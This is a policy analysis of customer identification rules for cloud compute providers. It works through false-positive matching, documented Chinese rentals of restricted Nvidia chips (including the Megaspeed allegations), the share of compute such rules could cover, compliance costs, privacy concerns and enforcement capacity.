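Linked customers are rare, so whoever does the matching will face the same problem as the workload classifiers. Suppose an authority has records on 10,000 customers below the threshold, and five of them are the same customer. Its software flags 99 percent of linked customers and 1 percent of the others. It will probably flag all five, along with about 100 of the 9,995 unrelated customers, so roughly one flag in 21 will be right. An official who treated each flag as proof would wrongly accuse about 100 companies.

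Even a 1 percent error rate per customer is hard to achieve, because the software has to compare pairs of customers to find links. Among 10,000 customers there are 49,995,000 possible pairs, and only ten of them join two of the five. If the software wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 100,000, it would produce about 500 false pairs. Coincidences that would be remarkable between two particular companies, such as a shared surname and address, turn up regularly among fifty million pairs.

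The usual reply is that the authority can check flagged customers further. It can screen everyone using evidence that is easy to gather, then use evidence that takes more work only on those who remain flagged. The error rates below are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the number of flagged customers can fall if each stage uses different evidence.

| Stage | Unrelated customers it passes on | Linked customers it passes on | Unrelated left | Linked left |
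|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 9,995 | 5 |
| Software compares account details | 1% | 99% | 100 | 5 |
| Staff trace owners and payments | 5% | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Customers document their projects | 10% | 90% | 0.5 | 4 |

Staff would examine about 105 files instead of 10,000, and only nine or ten customers would have to answer detailed questions. On average the process misses one of the five linked customers, but investigators would probably find it through the other four.

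The stages have to be fairly independent for this to work. If the software flagged 100 start-ups because they shared an incubator's address, and the staff then treated their shared lawyer as confirmation, nearly all of them would pass the second stage too. Because the incubator provides the lawyer, sharing one adds almost no evidence beyond the shared address. Bank statements showing that one company paid for another's chips would be much better evidence.

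Questioning customers also warns them. Partly for this reason, when American banks report a customer as suspicious, they are not allowed to tell the customer. Heim and colleagues, however, propose that compute providers ask customers for an explanation before reporting them. Providers could partly avoid this conflict by asking every customer above the record-keeping threshold the same questions about affiliates and other rentals, so that being asked would not signal suspicion.

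That line would also make the search much easier. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 customers, including the five, use more than a tenth of the threshold. The authority could start with those 200 and compare 19,900 pairs instead of nearly fifty million. At the first stage, the software would flag about two unrelated customers instead of 100. The search would miss anyone who had split a project into parts below the lower line, but that customer would have had to hide the links between many more companies, contracts and bank accounts.

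## Cases in which restricted customers rented advanced chips

Most Chinese organisations known to have rented chips they could not lawfully buy used much simpler arrangements than a chain of linked companies. Many went through a single middleman, and some publicly disclosed the rental themselves.

### Universities in the procurement records

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, according to a tender document from March 2024. It got the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reports that Reuters found the purchase by reviewing more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases. The arrangement was lawful because the United States had banned exporting both chips to China but had not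 banned renting access to them.

The university's rental was also too small to be covered by any threshold designed for frontier training. At the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed for an H100 in 2023, the university could have rented one eight-chip server for about a month, enough for roughly 8×10^21 FLOP. The 2024 proposed rule had no minimum, but it would probably have treated Yunda as a reseller, so Yunda, not Amazon, would have held the university's details.

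*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the case to argue for mandatory customer checks, on the grounds that only journalists uncovered the purchase. But the university itself had published the purchase, and an official could have found it in the same databases.

Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* names eleven state-linked organisations. Seven wanted advanced chips, and the other four mainly wanted AI models or general cloud services.

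| Customer | What it sought | Supplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS account with A100 and H100 servers, 200,000 yuan | Yunda Technology | Bought |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s, 85,000 yuan | Xiamen Hanwei | Bought, but AWS says the college used no restricted chips |
| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | Contract awarded |
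| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months, 196,000 yuan | Shenzhen Yunbing | Bought |
| Tsinghua University | Ten or more servers with eight A100s each, almost 500,000 yuan | Beijing Parallel Technology | Contract awarded |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year account with access to A100s | Inner Mongolia Tongfang | Contract awarded |
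| China Coal Research Institute | Four A100 servers | None named | Unknown |

Only the USTC institute wanted a large cluster, with 4,000 A100s. Their combined TPP would be about 20 million, above the limit in the November 2026 rule. The Commerce Department put USTC on the Entity List in May 2024, two months after the institute published its tender. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider behind the Hefei company, so the chips may have been in China, where Nvidia could sell A100s freely until 2022.

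Two former executives told Reuters that Amazon at the time had sales teams dedicated to Chinese customers, both in China and abroad. After Reuters asked about this business, Amazon added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts to say that some services were not available in its China regions.

### Renting in Southeast Asia

Chinese AI companies need far more chips than these universities did, and many have rented them in Southeast Asia. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had described remote access through the cloud as "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

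The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in November 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the chips for about $100 million from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to China's Inspur. Indosat knew who its customer was, and the rental was lawful. At about 40,000 TPP per chip, the cluster was nearly eight times the size that now requires a licence.

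An earlier Journal report, from June 2025, described a customer that did more to hide. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers to train a model. Their employer had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check end users in Singapore more strictly, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian entity instead, so the company registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The data centre knew who its customer was, so an identity check would have worked only if the data centre had been willing to report what it knew.

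Renting was lawful in both cases. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could rent chips from a nearby independent operator, but an exporter needed a licence to ship it the same chips. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023. According to the New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, serving customers in China remotely could still be unlawful if an operator did it on behalf of a Chinese company. The legality of a large rental can thus depend on whether the operator bought the chips for its own business or as a front for the customer.

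### Megaspeed

Singapore-based Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia in less than three years, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Tom's Hardware traces the company to a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed took its current name in Singapore in March 2023, and its assets grew from $33 million that year to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed, and the filings list the same two Singapore citizens as the only officers of both.

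Alice Huang reportedly stopped being Megaspeed's managing director in late 2023. But according to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), American agents interviewed her as chief executive when they inspected the company in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Anyone who checked only the current list of officers would have missed the person American officials believed to be running the company.

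Reuters has reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which include $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. The records include a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, a plausible price for a 72-chip rack of the kind Megaspeed advertises. If the 440 systems were such racks, they held about 32,000 chips, whose combined TPP was more than a hundred times the level that now requires a licence.

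The matching prices also suggest that Apex paid roughly the full cost of the hardware in advance. A customer might do this to reserve scarce capacity from a young company with little money, or because it was the real buyer. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix had pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. Anyone paying in advance would want such security, so the pledge fits either explanation.

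Culper Research, an American short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. American investigators have also looked into whether Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, is really a Chinese company. If it is, exporters would have needed a licence to supply it.

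A more serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips into China. In December 2025 Bloomberg compared the company's imports with the hardware in its known data centres and found that Megaspeed had imported more than it appeared to be using. The extra chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites Bloomberg did not know about.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American export rules. In November 2026 it announced an internal investigation (The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Alibaba calls the American action against Apex "erroneous" and denies that Apex diverted any restricted chips (Liang, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, 2026). Nvidia told the New York Times in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling, although it had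 put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, a month after investigators asked for its sales records.

Investigators have not publicly proved any of the allegations. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 Commerce announced that it was adding Apex, Megaspeed and five companies connected with Megaspeed to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no reports of criminal charges and points out that the department did not say any diversion had taken place. The records Reuters reviewed do not identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. Singapore's police are investigating too, but only for breaches of Singapore law, because the country does not enforce other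 governments' export controls.

### How much capacity is involved

Megaspeed's records cover contracts, which may differ from what it received or rented out. Reuters has also reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia.

Estimates for China as a whole are much rougher. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates ByteDance's American rentals at about 60,000 Blackwell chips and the American share of China's remote access at 13 percent. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of at least 460,000 Blackwell chips worldwide. But the group's range for ByteDance is wide, so the total could be between about 77,000 and 1.5 million. Rhodium's scenario, in which strict enforcement would double America's lead in compute, implies that rented chips, smuggled chips and approved H200 purchases together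 supply up to half of the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have in 2027.

SemiAnalysis published two further figures on 4 December 2026. One is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of its post. That would be about a million H100s if the figure includes power for servers and cooling, or about two million if it covers only the chips' own power. These chips are in China, so the figure does not measure rentals. The summary does not give SemiAnalysis's method.

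The other figure, which is closer to the rental market, is SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule took effect. At IFP's 2025 price for H200s, that sum would rent about 100,000 chips for five years. Some of this business may return once operators obtain licences, so the figure is better evidence of disruption in the rule's first two weeks than of how much capacity Chinese companies will lose.

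### Nvidia's limits on its customers

Nvidia began restricting its customers' business before the rule appeared. In July 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. In early November, Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

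Nvidia gave this instruction verbally and applied it to new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026). It was unclear whether partners had to comply. Asian operators warned of commercial difficulties, and Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business".

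Unlike a limit on capacity, a limit on the Chinese share of a provider's business lets larger providers rent more chips to Chinese customers. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and still comply with Nvidia's instruction, though this is more than sixty times the capacity that now requires a government licence. An operator with 1,000 H100s could rent them only 490, which is well below the licensing threshold. Large operators could also take on more Chinese customers by signing up more customers from elsewhere. The instruction still gave every operator a reason to find out which of its customers were Chinese.

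The limits became much stricter after the government published its rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cited a CNBC report that chip sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Two days later, *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders. Nvidia also said it did not plan to sell to Aivres while it finished checking the company.

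A private supplier can cut off a customer faster than a government can. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the Commerce Department listed it. But Nvidia can withhold only future chips, so a cutoff matters less to an operator that already has enough hardware. The complete ban that sellers reportedly imposed is stricter than the law, which requires a licence only above 12 million TPP. Because the ban covers orders of any size, a Chinese customer gains nothing by keeping its order small and has a strong reason to conceal its ownership.

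### Thousands of accounts for one user

AI companies have better evidence of customers spreading their use over many accounts, but it concerns access to finished models, not chips. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and trained their own models on the answers. One proxy service, which resells access, ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

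The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary user could easily reach. The developers could split the work easily because each question is independent and any account can ask it. A training cluster is much harder to divide. Anthropic's figures therefore show that some companies will use false accounts on a large scale when it is easy to do so, but not that they would divide a training cluster in the same way. Running a finished model on rented chips is between the two in difficulty, since separate copies of the model do not need to communicate.

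In April 2024 a state-backed Chinese centre for chip-design software stated in a tender that it had spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3, three times what Shenzhen University paid for access to chips. The centre announced the purchase publicly even though Anthropic's terms did not allow use from China.

### Who hid, and from whom

Eight of the ten chip customers described here were openly known. The seven in the Reuters list published their own tenders, although six went through a supplier and the cloud provider may not have known their names. INF Tech's provider knew who its customer was from the start. The company behind the Malaysian rental hid its identity from chip sellers, with the data centre's help. Apex signed under its own name, but whether it was the real buyer of Megaspeed's chips is still in dispute. Open customers are over-represented in this sample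 because journalists can find a published tender much more easily than a well-hidden owner.

None of the documented cases depended on staying below a compute threshold, because the United States had no such threshold for rentals before 19 November 2026. Most of the universities would have been far below the new limit, and INF Tech and Apex far above it. A customer may have split purchases for other reasons without being noticed, since no provider had to add up what related customers rented.

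The clearest documented case of staying under a limit is Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, the company designed successive chips for China to fall just below the US thresholds for performance and connection speed while remaining compatible with the same software. Nvidia did this legally and openly. The H800 complied with the 2022 rules because its connections to other chips were slower than the H100's. In October 2023 the US government dropped the connection-speed test and restricted the H800 too, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

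## Limits of coverage, cost, privacy and enforcement

The customers in these cases rented their chips, so someone could at least have asked who they were. Much AI compute is never rented, and know-your-customer rules for compute providers cannot cover it.

### Compute that nobody rents

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five best-equipped developers were using at that time. Combined with figures on ownership and smuggling, these estimates give a rough idea of what a rental check would cover.

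| Compute at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Share of world total | Reached by a rental check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 15% | Almost all |
| Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI | 3.2 million | 16% | Very little |
| Chips Chinese companies acquired legally | just over 1 million | 5% | Only if the owner rents them out, and then under Chinese law |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.7 million | 3% | No |
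| Everything else | about 12 million | 61% | In part |

The last row includes cloud capacity for ordinary customers, but also the advertising systems of Google and Meta, companies' own servers and national laboratories. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million H100 equivalents were available to rent commercially, excluding what American frontier developers use.

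For a scheme aimed at frontier AI, the first two rows matter most. Going by these rows, about half of the five developers' compute was in-house, so a check on rentals alone would have missed it. The split is approximate because Meta also began renting from other companies in late 2025. Developers can also move between the two rows. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun renting chips to Anthropic and Google, so a rental check would now cover chips that it would have missed a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, and a rental check would not cover any that it runs for itself.

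Know-your-customer rules would also miss most of the compute available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. According to King, ChinaTalk's analysts attribute about 1 million of these to remote rental, so providers could have checked who was using roughly a third of the total. King's own range for Chinese rentals is much wider, from 670,000, the sum of reported deals, to the entire 9 million on the market. As far as King knows, providers do not share the true figure with the US government. A duty to report would at least provide a count instead of this range.

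### Smuggled chips and foreign providers

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with the chips that indictments and journalists say were diverted, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusts down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each probably sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that is detected could be from 10 to 80 percent.

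Trade statistics offer some evidence that chips are smuggled into China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips cost perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which helps explain why Chinese companies have rented so much compute. If customer checks make renting harder, more of these companies may buy smuggled chips despite the higher price.

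Foreign providers outside China probably hold a modest share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Another 3 percent belongs to xAI, 5 percent belongs to Chinese companies, and 3 percent was smuggled. The remaining 18 percent includes chips owned by CoreWeave and other American companies. American law could therefore reach most of the market without help from abroad.

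The exceptions can still be large. The Carnegie Endowment describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. The 2024 proposed rule would have placed no duty on a Japanese company renting out its own chips. The November 2026 rule can cover such a deal because the chips are subject to American export law, but it would not cover a provider that used only Huawei's chips.

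Peer-to-peer marketplaces, where people rent spare chips to strangers, are much smaller. Nobody publishes a reliable count, but if they offered the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, that would be 0.1 percent of the world total. Many of the machines are home computers with slow connections, so these marketplaces matter less for frontier training than for small jobs that a customer wants to keep anonymous. The 2024 proposed rule defined a provider as any US person offering any IaaS product. Read literally, that would require someone who lists one gaming computer to write a customer identification program. It would make more sense to place this duty on the company that runs the marketplace and handles the payments.

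### Covering owners and other countries

Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies should monitor and record their own use once they can exceed the threshold. They thought the president would probably need to issue a new order, since the 2021 order covers only IaaS, and they left the details to further research.

A developer that owns its chips has no customer to identify, so the duty would amount to reporting on itself. Google, for example, must already decide how to divide its chips among its cloud business, DeepMind and its other products, and its records of those decisions could form the basis of a report. A government would still want outside evidence, and could compare the report with chip sellers' delivery records and the electricity supplied to the site, since a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to build without suppliers, permitting authorities and a power company knowing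 about it. The AI laws in California and the EU already avoid the problem by placing their duties on the developer, whether or not it owns its chips.

Egan and Heim's model for other countries is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven established in 1989. Its 40 recommendations for fighting money laundering and related crimes include customer checks, and each member puts the recommendations into its own law. Members assess one another, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious failings so that banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more caution. FATF cannot impose fines, but economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country placed on its "grey list" loses capital inflows worth about 7.6 percent of its GDP.

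A compute equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) could publish standards for identity checks and name countries whose providers ignored them. It would have a stronger threat than FATF does, because the United States could withhold chips. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy instead, particularly in Japan and in Europe, which hosts about a quarter of the world's data centres. They expected Britain to worry about the burden on business, and Japan to find national security more persuasive than public safety.

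FATF's record suggests that countries find it easier to pass such rules than to apply them. In a 2022 review, FATF found that about half of the countries it had assessed had the laws needed to establish who owns a company, but only 9 percent were using them effectively. The United States would also be asking others to trace company owners shortly after exempting its own companies from its ownership register. A threat to withhold chips would put little pressure on China, the country that American officials worry about most. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed.

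### What the checks would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposed rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mainly because the Bureau didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. For the low estimate, it counted 25 providers and assumed many of them already collected similar information. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud computing. The average annual cost per company is about $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

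These sums would be trivial for Amazon, but for a small provider the hours may matter more. The Bureau estimated that each company would spend 274 hours learning about the rule, writing an identification program and beginning to apply it, then 91 hours a year on updates and certification. Companies with foreign resellers would spend another 184 hours. At a firm with ten employees, the initial 274 hours would take one of them about seven weeks of full-time work. A reseller could avoid some of this work by adopting the program of the provider whose chips it resells.

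Banks' experience suggests that compliance takes a larger share of small companies' budgets. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office examined eleven banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost each of the three smallest about 2 percent of its operating expenses, compared with less than 1 percent for each of the three largest.

The Bureau refused to exempt small providers because an attacker could rent from one of them and do just as much damage. That reasoning holds for hackers, who need only one server, but it is much weaker for frontier training, since a provider with 200 chips cannot host a frontier run. A scheme aimed only at the largest models could exempt such providers and lose almost no coverage of frontier training.

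Most of the 21 organisations and individuals who commented on the Bureau's first notice, in 2021, expected the rules to be a burden. They disagreed about how many companies the rules should cover. Some wanted a broad definition that would catch as many attackers as possible, while others feared that it would cover companies selling finished software over the internet. Several asked to be allowed to check risky customers more thoroughly than others, and the Bureau's proposal allows this. The Bureau's cost estimate covers only administrative work and leaves out any business that providers would lose.

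### What banks get for the money

Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, and those worldwide spent $274.1 billion, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions figures cited by Egan and Heim. The company sells compliance products, so it has an interest in the size of the market. Estimating how much crime this spending prevents is much harder.

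The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy deprives criminals of less than 0.1 percent of their proceeds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Nobody knows criminals' total income precisely, and Pol's comparison leaves out the crimes that the rules deter. But even if the authorities recovered ten times as much, criminals would still keep about 99 percent of their proceeds.

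Most reports also seem to go unused. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their reports of suspicious activity in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. The true share may be higher, since banks don't always hear when an investigator uses a report, and the institute was campaigning for lighter rules. Investigators at the US tax authority value the reports more, and have said that in over four-fifths of the cases they recommend for prosecution, a bank or business had filed a report connected with the main suspect. That doesn't prove the reports helped, since people who handle large amounts of cash generate many reports anyway.

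Much of this comparison does not apply to a scheme for frontier customers, as Heim and Egan argued, because so few customers would be checked. Suppose the full check on the Singapore company with the $65 million order takes 500 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. It would cost $50,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the order. Checking a hundred such customers would cost the industry $5 million. Officials could read a hundred files properly, whereas American banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year. The task would also be easier. Banks are supposed to pick out criminal money from ordinary payments, while this scheme is mainly meant to identify who is training large models, and a correct file does that even if the customer has done nothing wrong.

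The light check for everyone looks much more like banking. At the Bureau's estimate of twenty minutes each, checking a million foreign accounts would take 333,000 hours and cost about $33 million, mostly to identify people running websites. The November 2026 rule falls somewhere in between, because its threshold is high but a supplier must still learn enough about its other sizeable customers to be sure that none has a Chinese parent. Suppliers therefore have to check many companies that will never need a licence.

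### Privacy, rivals and customers who leave

Americans have rejected a know-your-customer rule on privacy grounds before. In December 1998, federal bank regulators proposed requiring banks to find out where each customer's money came from and watch for unusual transactions. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups campaigned against the proposal, and one regulator alone received more than 250,000 comments, nearly all opposed. The agencies withdrew it three months later. Congress required identity checks in 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

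The privacy objection to cloud customer checks is that a government that can find out who rents each server can identify the person behind an anonymous website, including a journalist or a dissident living under a hostile regime. In Issues in Science and Technology, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security replies that the checks would not show the government what users store or run, and that banks make similar reports without subjecting their customers to surveillance. The first point is fair, but the second is contested. The ACLU joined a lawsuit against the Bank Secrecy Act in the 1970s because it considered bank reporting a form of surveillance. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, but the comparison with banks is unlikely to reassure people who still object to bank reporting.

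Egan and Heim would limit the intrusion by setting a high threshold and relying on information that the provider already needs for billing. Their scheme would affect a few large companies, which have much less claim to anonymity than individuals. The privacy objection is therefore strongest against a light check with no minimum threshold, and especially against the 2024 proposed rule's requirement to record the IP address and time of each access. But the high threshold protects privacy only while it stays high, and billing data reveals little about what a customer is doing. A government that wanted to know more would come under pressure to lower the threshold or require more than billing data.

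Large developers worry instead about revealing their plans to cloud providers that compete with them. Anthropic, for example, rents compute from Google and SpaceX, which both develop competing models and already know how many chips Anthropic uses. If they also had to collect the purpose, start date and planned length of each training run, they would learn about Anthropic's next model in advance. The developer could send those details directly to the government, so that the provider would only have to confirm the number of chips and hours used.

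Foreign governments' main concern is American access to their citizens' data. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said it had not happened. In 2021, several commenters asked the Bureau to make its rules consistent with the EU's data protection law. The Bureau answered that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption, but a European court would not be bound to accept that answer. Governments in Southeast Asia have a newer grievance with the November 2026 rule, which singles out five countries as likely routes for diverted chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't set out the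 evidence against each country.

Some of the 2021 commenters warned that foreign customers would leave for providers based elsewhere. A customer with a website can move in an afternoon, but one who needs 8,000 connected chips has far fewer alternatives because American companies own most of the supply. Avoiding an identity check is hardly worth the trouble of moving, but companies facing refusal are much more likely to move. Huawei's rise shows that Chinese buyers will turn to domestic chips when they have to, although the cause was a halt in Nvidia's official exports to China, not identity checks.

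### Who would inspect the providers

Federal and state examiners usually visit American banks every twelve to eighteen months, and each bank must also arrange independent tests of its controls. Compute providers have no examiner, and the 2024 proposed rule relied mainly on yearly certifications from the providers themselves.

The Bureau estimated that reviewing providers' notifications would cost the government $409,200 a year. At the hourly rate it used, that pays for 4,000 hours of work, or about two full-time employees. But its inputs, 500 notifications each reviewed by two people for ten hours apiece, actually come to just over $1 million, or five employees. Either budget is enough to read the notifications, but not to visit data centres to check whether they are true.

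The Bureau would have to divide its attention between these rules and its other work, which includes controlling exports of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and about $235 million for 2026, after the administration had asked for $303 million. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Reuters reported that August that the Bureau's backlog of licence applications was the longest in more than three decades, and the November 2026 rule will add to it. By comparison, the president's 2024 budget included $229 million and 350 staff for FinCEN, which deals only with financial crime and can also rely on bank examiners.

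Existing inspections are also designed to check on the chips rather than identify who uses them. An official or a manufacturer who visits a data centre can count the machines, which helps to reveal missing chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving 50,000 missing. But a visit shows only where the chips are that day. A Chinese broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia sent staff to confirm that the buyer had installed the servers. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. To find out who uses a cluster remotely, an inspector would need the provider's contracts and login records, and enough technical knowledge to interpret them.

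A regulator could learn a lot at lower cost by posing as a customer. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did this with firms that set up companies, sending them more than 7,000 enquiries across over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for the identification that international standards require. A compute regulator could place test orders under invented names, or ask a reseller for capacity on behalf of an unnamed client, and see who asks questions. This would work well for the light check. Officials would find it harder to imitate a company with $65 million to spend, but there would be few enough of those companies for officials to review each one's real file.

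### What a provider may leave unasked

Rules that depend on a provider's "knowledge" make inspection harder, because the inspector must establish what the provider's staff knew as well as what they did. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, but the Bureau has long told exporters that they have no duty to check what a customer tells them unless there are warning signs. A provider whose reseller describes its clients only as "regional technology firms" is therefore in a fairly strong legal position if it hears nothing suspicious.

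The standard also affects what a provider chooses to measure. A company that installs software to recognise training runs will sometimes see a warning that it has to explain later, which a competitor without the software avoids. The 2024 proposed rule would have reduced the competitor's advantage by making it a violation to fail to report a training run that the provider "knows or should know" about. The November 2026 rule, which requires due diligence on customers, also tends to reduce it.

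A fixed list of questions would work better than a standard based on what a reasonable company should have suspected. If every provider had to ask resellers for their ten largest clients, an inspector could check whether the answers were on file. The rules could then protect a provider from penalties for a customer's lies if it had asked the questions, checked the answers against public records and kept the results. But dishonest customers would know the questions in advance and could prepare for them.

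### Penalties and the banks of 1985

The Bank of Boston penalty that ended American banks' long neglect of cash reporting was only about 0.04 percent of the transfers the bank had failed to report. But other banks could see that they might be next, and dozens admitted their own violations to the Treasury. The Treasury fined Crocker National Bank $2.25 million later in 1985 and Bank of America $4.75 million early in 1986. Congress had also strengthened the penalties in 1984, so the Boston case was probably not the only reason the neglect ended.

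Egan and Heim conclude that a compute regulator should be willing to heavily penalise deliberate violations while helping companies that are trying to comply. The 2024 proposed rule relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction and prison sentences for wilful violations. The fine for the Singapore company's order could reach $130 million. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay the Bureau a $300 million fine for selling to Huawei without licences.

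Even large fines do not keep every company honest. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had limited its compliance budget for years and left most of its transactions unmonitored, despite decades of examinations and well-known penalties against other banks. A compute provider with one very large customer and no regular examiner would be at least as tempted to neglect compliance.

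Heavy penalties can also produce too many reports. The economist Előd Takáts has shown that if a bank faces a large fine for missing a suspicious transaction and no penalty for reporting a harmless one, it will report almost everything, and investigators will struggle to find the cases that matter. A high threshold limits this problem, because a provider with five frontier customers can report all five without overwhelming investigators. At the light tier, where the same provider may have a million accounts, the regulator would have to reward accurate reports as well as penalize failures to report.
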